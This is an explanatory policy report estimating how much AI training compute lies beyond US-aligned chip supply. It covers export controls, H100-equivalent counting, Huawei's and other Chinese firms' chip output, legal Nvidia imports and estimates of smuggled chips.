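# How much frontier AI training can run outside US-aligned chip supply

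## What counts as compute outside US-aligned supply

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Almost all of it comes from specialised chips, and training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of them. Companies in the United States and a few allied economies control most of the supply chain for these chips. Their governments can therefore block sales or, in principle, attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer to protect its models against misuse. A developer can refuse such conditions if it can train on Chinese-made chips or on foreign chips already installed in China. Estimates of how much compute is beyond these governments' reach depend heavily on what the analyst counts.

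### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia, an American company, accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design their own chips. Most of these firms own no factories and send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the most advanced fabrication. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, consists of stacks of memory that sit beside each logic die in the same package and supply it with data. TSMC joins the memory and logic in a step called advanced packaging. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

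A step that so few firms control is a supply chokepoint, because they can stop a buyer by refusing to sell. Supply is tighter at some steps than at others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production. Memory and packaging limited AI chip output that year, while most advanced logic went into other products. A buyer who loses access to HBM has the fewest alternative suppliers.

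Huawei built a separate supply chain after US controls cut it off from TSMC. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, makes its logic chips, and the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC are beginning to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects that, without ASML's best machines, SMIC will probably not make chips denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade. Huawei's chips made up about 6% of AI chips shipped in 2025.

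### From refusing chips to requiring safeguards

Chips are easier to control than training data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to see. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists the properties that make chips easier to control: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, sellers can exclude a buyer, and anyone can count arithmetic operations. A government that licenses chip exports, or a cloud company that rents out chips, could therefore make access depend on minimum safeguards against misuse that every frontier developer would have to meet. These might include testing a model for help with weapons before release, or securing its files against theft. A developer who broke the terms would lose the next shipment or the rental account.

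Some of the means to do this exist. Cloud providers already suspend customers who break their rules, and Ansari rates that power as deployable today. But the export controls he describes depend on a chip's performance and destination, so a clause about safeguards would be a new kind of term for these licences.

The case for including every developer in such a scheme comes from the economics of public goods. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what a community's members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. Under a best-shot rule the community gets only the largest single contribution, and under a weakest-link rule only the smallest. A sea wall follows the weakest-link rule when each household on an island builds one stretch of it. If nine households build to three metres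 and the tenth to one metre, a two-metre flood gets in, and the nine gain nothing by building higher.

Protection against AI misuse is similar, since someone blocked by one developer's safeguards can go to another developer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous capabilities.

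Hirshleifer's formula needs one correction here. It takes the minimum over the whole community, but a badly guarded model does little damage if it is too weak to help anyone do harm. The minimum should cover only developers able to build a dangerous model, and that ability depends largely on compute. If a dangerous model needs some amount of compute C*, the formula becomes X = min xᵢ over developers who can obtain at least C*. A supplier's condition can raise xᵢ for everyone who buys from that supplier, but it fails if even one developer gets C* elsewhere. Better algorithms also lower C* by reducing the compute that a given capability requires, which Ansari counts among the main threats to governing AI through hardware.

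Washington has so far used its position mostly to deny chips. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of chips above set levels of arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic as the originals but had slower links between chips, and new rules barred those a year later. Controls on HBM followed in December 2024. A third chip for China, the much slower H20, stayed on sale until April 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Washington then began to loosen its policy. It approved limited H20 exports again later in 2025, but IFP, a US think tank, reports that Chinese regulators banned their own firms from buying them. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, the most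 powerful AI chip that Washington had yet cleared for China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

### Three classes of compute

Enforcement depends on whether anyone in the US-aligned supply chain can still refuse the user something. Location and ownership are both poor guides to that. On ownership, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on.

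The chips that are under conditions, or could easily be put under them, are those that developers in the United States and allied countries buy or rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Nobody can switch these chips off remotely, but their users need the next generation within a couple of years and would lose a lot by defying a supplier.

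Rented compute abroad consists of chips in data centres outside China that Chinese developers use remotely. A US-aligned government or company can act on this hardware, and the operator can close an account within hours, but ChinaTalk describes the controls on remote access as weak to nonexistent. Ansari warns that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access directly concerns these chips. They form a separate class from the other two because conditions can be placed on their use but are not yet reliably applied, and because they make up about 1 million of the 2.8 million units of compute that China could use, by ChinaTalk's median estimate.

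The unconditioned pool is the remaining compute, where no supplier or government in the US-aligned chain can set or enforce conditions on a developer's use. It includes Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese firms bought legally. An H800 that arrived in 2023 needs no further permission to run. Chips that stop working unless a regulator renews a remote licence would change that, but Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread. H200s sold under new licences also join the pool once delivered, although the licence gives the seller leverage over the next delivery. Nvidia can still refuse to repair smuggled machines, but ChinaTalk regards the effect on their owners as an open question.

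"Unconditioned" means only that the US-aligned side places no conditions on the compute. Beijing could still impose its own safeguards on every chip in the pool, and a developer under those rules would not be the one with the weakest safeguards.

Some Chinese chips contain parts from US-aligned suppliers. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls of December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that about a third of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year still depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Counts can differ several-fold depending on whether they include chips with foreign parts. The US Commerce Department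 put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while the best estimate in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) is about 800,000. You, Somala and Edelman suspect that the official number covers only chips made with an entirely Chinese supply chain.

A finished 910C counts unconditionally as compute outside US-aligned supply, wherever its components came from, because nobody can recall its dies. Next year's production of such chips does not count automatically, because tighter enforcement on foreign memory could still prevent it.

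### Counting in H100-equivalents

Analysts usually add up such different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. They generally use the speed for 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a peak of about 1,000 trillion, or 0.51 H100e, so 100,000 of these chips count as roughly 51,000 H100e.

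The conversion to H100e can go wrong because reported chip speeds vary. You et al. found published speeds for an older Huawei chip, the 910B, ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, and twice that for 8-bit. At the 16-bit speeds, a stock of 100,000 910Bs equals 28,000 to 40,000 H100e, even if the chip count is exact.

A more serious problem is that peak arithmetic leaves out memory bandwidth, which often limits a chip before its arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* defines memory bandwidth as the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its compute units. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same logic and so the same H100e value, but the 950PR moves data from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT at 4. H100e can also understate a chip's usefulness. The H20 counts as about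 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users, because Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory. Huawei's projected 2028 output using only Chinese HBM is about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic and 3.2% in memory bandwidth.

H100e also leaves out networking. An H800 counts as exactly 1 H100e, although the slower links that made it legal to export are a handicap in large training runs, where chips sit idle waiting for data from one another. Software is also missing from the unit and matters at least as much. According to Epoch AI, the choice of program for running a model can change output more than tenfold on the same hardware. Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's, so H100e probably overstates what Chinese chips can do in training. For serving models, it can overstate or understate capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports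 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e is still the best available unit for a first count, because designers publish arithmetic speeds for nearly every chip.

### A share of what?

Policy arguments usually quote the outside supply as a percentage, which varies widely with the total used as the denominator. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, includes rented chips abroad. Without them, its medians add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025, a fair first approximation of the unconditioned pool.

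| Quantity | Measured against | Share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in China plus rented chips, 2.8 million H100e | World stock, about 20 million | 14% | ChinaTalk |
| Chips in China only, 1.8 million | World stock, about 20 million | 9% | ChinaTalk |
| Chips in China only, 1.8 million | Compute that Chinese developers use, about 2.8 million | 64% | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei's 2026 output, 0.88 million | Nvidia's 2026 output, 23 million | under 4% | Epoch AI |
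| Huawei's Horinger data centre | Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre | 7% | Epoch AI |

A country's share of the world's stock of AI compute is the natural measure of its power in AI, and sources roughly agree on China's share. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 is in China. But this measure is slow to reflect changes in the market. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a year's production shows trends sooner. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia alone ships the equivalent of every AI chip in China in about a month.

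The same pool is large relative to China's own use. ChinaTalk reached its figure of 2.8 million by counting chips, and its separate estimate, based on what China's models need for training and serving, came to nearly the same number. If both are right, chips inside China cover about two thirds of what its developers use. Because chips are scarce, current use is a poor guide to how much they would buy if they could. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is likewise about 3% of the world stock but roughly a third of China's.

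These shares don't show whether a safeguards condition would hold, because the weakest-link problem concerns one developer and one model. The relevant denominator is the largest single training run. A pool of 1.8 million H100e would be more than three times the size of a hypothetical 500,000 H100e run, but smaller than a hypothetical run of 2 million. A developer also can't use chips scattered across hundreds of sites as if they were all at one site. The comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 gives some idea of how far a single Chinese site can trail the largest American one.

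This raises two questions. The first is how much compute the unconditioned pool holds, now and through 2030, after allowing for weak memory, poor links and chips already serving users. The second is how much of that compute one developer would need to gather to train a model of a given capability without accepting anyone's terms.

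## Counting the AI chips China makes

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, but it does not publish how many chips it ships. Analysts therefore estimate the number by counting parts, many of which came from foreign suppliers whose sales appear in company accounts. The calculation that converts parts into chips is short enough for a reader to check.

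### From parts to chips

Suppose a company has D working logic dies and S working memory stacks, and each chip takes d dies and s stacks. The number of chips it can finish is

N = Y × min(D/d, S/s)

where Y is the packaging yield, the share of assembled packages that work. The input that runs out first sets the total, and more of the other one adds nothing.

D itself depends on a yield, because defects spoil some of the dies that foundries print on each silicon wafer. The bank Mizuho, quoted by Wccftech, put SMIC's yield at about 30% in 2025. Epoch AI (2026) explains that yield falls exponentially with die area because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measure about 665 square millimetres, and those in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, measure about 400. If 30% of the larger dies work, the same density of defects implies that about 48% of the smaller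 ones do, which is probably why Huawei shrank them.

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). On that estimate, a logic wafer that SMIC starts after April 2026 yields no chips before 2027. Epoch AI assumes five months for memory wafers.

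Ignoring the delay leads to large errors because published capacity figures often describe the end of a year. For instance, CXMT's HBM capacity should rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve gives 360,000 wafers, but the chips finished in 2026 use wafers from August 2025 to July 2026, which total roughly 100,000 if capacity rises steadily. In Epoch AI's model, the two timing corrections together cut Huawei's 2026 chip output using Chinese HBM to a quarter of the uncorrected figure.

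The last step is to multiply the number of each chip model by its H100e value. An Ascend 950 counts as 0.505 H100e. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's and gets about 0.8.

### Why memory sets the total

Huawei had large stocks of foreign-made dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2024 it got around US export controls by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies this way, usable in both the 910C and the older 910B. The paper also counts 13 million stacks of HBM that reached China. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and the date they took effect.

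A 910C takes two dies and eight of these 16 GB stacks, so the die bank was enough for 1.45 million 910Cs and the memory for 1.6 million, before any packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, which lowers the memory limit to 1.3 million, close to the die limit.

The difference is that SMIC can replace the dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends that year because of a shortage of HBM. A rough calculation suggests that dies probably won't be the limit in 2026 either. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.1 million dies. About 140 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Even at a 30% yield and with a fifth of packages failing, Huawei would need about 64,000 wafers. That is about six weeks' worth of the 45,000 wafers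 a month that Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated for SMIC's advanced lines at the end of 2025.

How much foreign HBM was left for 2026 can be worked out from Epoch AI's published assumptions:

- Huawei's 80% share of 13 million stacks is 10.4 million.
- Its production in late 2024 and in 2025 came to 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, or 6.08 million stacks in working chips.
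- At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to get there.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks, at eight per chip and the same yield, make 280,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it assumes that HBM smuggled in during 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, leaving more of the stockpiled HBM for later. That brings the 2026 figure to 430,000.

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so small changes in the assumptions change it a lot. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have enough from the stockpile for only 150,000 chips, and at 90% it would have enough for 410,000. A ten-point change in the packaging yield has the same effect. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year, which would leave almost nothing for 2026. But 910C boards were still selling at rising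 prices in September 2026, according to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. That fits Epoch AI's version better, although some of those boards could have been made in 2025.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI bases its estimate for 2026 on the memory each chip uses. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions: the 950PR is for reading users' requests, and the 950DT is for training models and generating answers.

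| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 0.80 | 344,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 884,000 |

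China's total matches Epoch AI's published figure of about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is under 4% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips, about four times as many as China, and they average 3.9 H100e each.

Between 2025 and 2026, Huawei's unit count nearly doubles from about 800,000, but its total computing power grows by only about two thirds, because half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs, which have less computing power than the 910C that dominated in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its chip sales data, puts the 2025 total at 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

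The four lines of the table are not equally reliable. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is Huawei's reported production target, and Tom's Hardware reports that full-scale shipments start only in the second half of the year. Whether Huawei can reach the target also depends on the chip's memory. Huawei calls it HBM, under the name HiBL 1.0, and does not say who makes it. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM, because the 950PR reads memory at half the speed of the 910C and a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies. If the memory were HBM, the target would be out of reach, because 750,000 chips would need several times the HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese makers this year.

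The same chip explains why an earlier forecast looks too low. Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. They expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to theirs, at 240,000. Huawei got past the limit by designing a chip that uses slower memory instead of scarce HBM. Analysts using the formula above therefore have to check each year that the designer still needs every input in it. The slower memory has drawbacks in use, which matter for how well these chips train models.

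The 950DT figures are the weakest. Huawei has scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter of 2026, so nearly all 320,000 would have to come at the very end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (November 2026) found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of its newest HBM to several chip designers, but reportedly only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production from it. The calculation for 2026 relies on both companies.

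The estimate of smuggled HBM is even more speculative. Epoch AI treated above-usual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, as illicit sales and divided it by $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result a scenario. Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed in 2025, after they exposed it. The Standard reports that HBM on China's grey market costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. If the distributors charged three times the assumed price, the same revenue would correspond to a third of the memory, enough for about 27,000 chips instead of 80,000.

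Huawei's revenue forecast gives a rough check on the whole mix. Based on orders it already held, the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At the start of the year a 950PR cost roughly 60,000 yuan ($9,000) and a 910C about 90,000 yuan ($13,400), at the exchange rate in a German news article, *Huawei-Aktie* (2026). At those prices the 950PRs and 910Cs alone would bring in $12.5 billion. The 950DTs would add $6.4 billion at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumed, or nearly $12 billion at the price Huawei was quoting by September. Huawei may have left most 950DTs out of its forecast, since the chip was not yet on sale, and chips it keeps for its own cloud earn no sales revenue. Still, the sales figures don't support a count of 320,000 950DTs. Demand is not the obstacle, since DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

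Removing every 950DT from the table leaves 1.18 million chips, equivalent to about 720,000 H100s, or 3% of Nvidia's output. At the high end of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is 6%. The chip count is uncertain by hundreds of thousands, but this hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which supports the total but gives little information about the mix of chip models.

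### Rival counts for 2025

The estimates for 2025 are further apart than those for any other recent year. US officials estimated 200,000 chips, while Mizuho estimated more than 700,000. Epoch AI collected several other estimates and settled on roughly 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, close to the more detailed split that Patel and colleagues had published. The investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The table converts these counts to H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 910B as 0.32 and a 910C as 0.80.

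| Source | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 570,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 540,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 | 160,000 at most |

Bernstein's chip count is 13% below that of Patel and colleagues, but its estimate of their total compute is almost a third lower, because the two sources disagree about how many of the chips were 910Cs. A chip count that isn't broken down by model is therefore a poor basis for estimating compute.

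The official figure of 200,000 chips cannot be Huawei's total. Huawei earned about $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, which would average $37,500 per chip, nearly three times what a 910C cost at the start of 2026. If the total were 800,000, the average would be about $9,400, which is plausible for a mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. Some of the revenue may come from servers and networking, but hardly enough to explain an average of $37,500.

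### Dies, chips and H100e

Public estimates differ partly because some count dies and others count chips. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so 1 million dies could be 1 million 910Bs or 500,000 910Cs. Nvidia has mixed the two units as well. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that it had sold 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, and each chip has two, so the number of chips was 3 million. Nvidia also first named its Rubin server rack the NVL144, after the number of dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, after the number of packages.

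The most common error about Huawei is counting dies as chips, and it goes back to a Bloomberg report of September 2025. Citing people familiar with the plans, Bloomberg wrote that Huawei would distribute about 1.6 million dies in 2026, up from as many as 1 million in 2025. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) repeats Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 910Cs for 2026, each with two dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) adds 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies. Together that is 1.6 million dies (600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4) in 700,000 chips. A month later, CEO Insights Asia (2025) printed the plan as "as many as 1.6 million chips".

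The 1.6 million dies amount to about 640,000 H100e if each one matches a die in a 910C. Mistaking each die for a whole 910C chip gives 1.28 million H100e, and mistaking each for one H100e gives 1.6 million.

The mistake is now harder to spot because Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 1.5 million chips looks close to the number of dies in the reported plan. Each chip in the estimate has two dies, so it implies 3 million dies, nearly double the plan. Most of these are the smaller dies used in the 950, so Epoch AI's estimate exceeds the plan by only about a third in silicon area.

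Bloomberg's numbers also include dies Huawei already had in inventory and reflect Huawei's own yield forecasts, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog's copy of the story. They measure what Huawei could use in a year, so adding them to a count of the TSMC die bank would count some dies twice.

### The other Chinese makers

ChinaTalk counted the chips of ten Chinese designers through the end of 2025, although its figures for some smaller firms stop in mid-2025. It took Huawei's figures from Epoch AI and most of the others from company reports.

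| Maker | Chips to date | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Huawei, 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |
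| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 | 0.37 |

Huawei's rivals together sold almost as many chips as Huawei, but their chips are much weaker and provide only 23% of the compute. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e for the total. The uncertainty is mostly about the speed of each chip, especially Huawei's, and less about the number of chips.

Cambricon is the only maker with a filing detailed enough to work out its sales. It reported sales of 117,436 units across all product lines in its 2025 annual report. Epoch AI used the revenue figures to separate the main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, from the small chips that Cambricon sells for use in devices. The small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024 on about 13,900 units, or 471 yuan each. Assuming the same price in 2025, their revenue of 3.39 million yuan that year implies about 7,200 units, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan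 590s. Cambricon shipped another 25,000 in 2024. The two-year total is 135,000, a fifth below ChinaTalk's figure of 170,000. At 0.26 H100e per chip, the difference is about 9,000 H100e, or 1% of the Chinese total.

The speed of the Siyuan 590 matters more than that correction. Epoch AI counts the chip as 0.26 H100e, based on a reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second. A slide said to come from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder gives a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion, which would make the chip worth 0.35 H100e and raise Cambricon's total by a third.

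Cambricon reportedly aims for 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. That target is better read as a ceiling, because at the 590's 80 GB per chip, 300,000 chips would need 24 million GB of HBM, about as much as all the 950DTs that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese memory. In September The Standard reported that Cambricon had raised the indicated price of the 690 by 20% to 30% in two months because memory was so expensive. It also reported that Iluvatar had doubled this year's shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to 100,000 chips, partly by diverting chips it had meant to use itself. That is nearly twice what Iluvatar had sold in total by mid-2025, but only about 18,000 H100e.

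The simplest way to estimate China's total output in 2026 is to scale up from Huawei's. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at about 80%, in line with ChinaTalk's figures, so if Huawei makes 880,000 H100e, all Chinese designers together make about 1.1 million. Adding the 904,000 made in earlier years brings cumulative output to about 2.0 million H100e by the end of 2026, more than half of it made that year. If the 950DTs slip into 2027, the cumulative total is about 1.8 million.

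Nearly all of these chips should be used in China. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2026 that the company could not make enough to meet domestic demand, according to *Глава Huawei*, a Russian news story from ServerNews. He added that Huawei supplied a limited number of customers abroad, and chips sold to them must be subtracted from the Chinese total.

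## Counting the foreign chips held in China

Chinese firms bought some of their foreign chips legally and got others from smugglers. The legal sellers are public companies, so their accounts give a fairly firm count of those chips. Estimates of smuggled chips rely on court cases, newspaper interviews and customs records, and range from under 200,000 H100e to more than 2 million.

### Legal purchases up to 2025

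ChinaTalk counted legal imports one model at a time, mostly from Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
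| AMD MI250X and MI308X | before October 2022; 2024 to 2025 | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

The 90% range is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of that uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold all over the world, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. The A800, H800 and H20 were made for Chinese customers, which makes them much easier to count.

H20s make up three quarters of the chips and about half of the compute. They were expensive for their arithmetic speed because buyers were paying for their fast memory. China imported almost $18 billion of them, according to Epoch AI, which comes to about $12,000 per chip and $80,000 per H100e, while an H100 sold for roughly $25,000.

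ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have since failed. The oldest models in the table, the A100, A800 and MI250X, are the most likely to have failed, but even if all of them had, the total would fall by only 101,000 H100e, or 22%.

### The licensed H200 trade of 2026

The count above leaves out the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and so counts as 1 H100e. Washington began reviewing export applications for it case by case in January 2026 and approved more than ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to The Indian Express. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported that in March Nvidia was restarting H200 production for China.

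On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20. She also said Nvidia had stopped shipping them, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Converting the revenue to H100e requires assuming a price per chip. If an H200 sold for $25,000, about what an H100 cost, $2.4 billion bought 96,000 chips, or 96,000 H100e. The total would be 120,000 at $20,000 each and 80,000 at $30,000. The actual price may be closer to $30,000, since the H200 has more memory than the H100 and Washington takes 25% of these sales. The mix of chips affects the estimate more than the price does. Nvidia's licences also cover the H20, and $2.4 billion spent entirely on H20s at $12,000 each would have bought 200,000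 chips, equivalent to only 30,000 H100e.

A much larger number of H200s may be waiting in Hong Kong. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, puts it at around 600,000. Chinese regulators held back approval for large imports because they want firms to rely less on American technology. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, about six times the quarter's $2.4 billion in licensed sales. Either Nvidia sold most of them in earlier quarters, someone is holding them unsold, or the figure is wrong. If the figure is right, Beijing could more than double China's stock of legally imported compute by letting them in. Some of these chips may already be included in the $2.4 billion, so adding the two figures could double-count them.

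While it lasts, the halt also weakens the leverage over the next delivery that a licence gives the seller.

### Smuggled chips, counted as they leave

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. Nearly every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then pass through a dealer or shell company to a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the chips leaving supply chains and once from the chips reaching users in China. Both estimates use simulations that repeatedly draw every uncertain input at random.

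Twelve cases of chip diversion, drawn from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two of the cases account for 89% of that compute.

In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of selling $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which they say sent most of them on to China. They specify only $510 million of servers that arrived, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

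Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the other. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, in storage or elsewhere in Asia, so Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from none to all of them. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed has a network of owners who may have ties to China, which makes diversion more plausible but doesn't show where the chips are.

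The calculation from cases to a total is

T = r × (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) / d

where c is the compute alleged in each case, a is the share of it that reached China, r is a general discount for false or overstated reports, and d is the detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that investigators and journalists have found. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two big cases, and counting the small ones in full, gives these figures:

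| Case | Alleged H100e | Share that reached China | H100e counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's median for r is 80%, which cuts the 191,000 to 153,000. The last step is to divide by the detection rate:

- At 10%, the total is 1.53 million H100e.
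- At 25%, it is 612,000.
- At 80%, it is 191,000.

Epoch AI's simulation of this method gave a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only d in the hand calculation gives totals close to both ends of that interval, so almost all the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Because the total varies with 1/d, it is much more sensitive to errors in d when d is low. Lowering d from 25% to 10% adds about 900,000 H100e, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes about 420,000.

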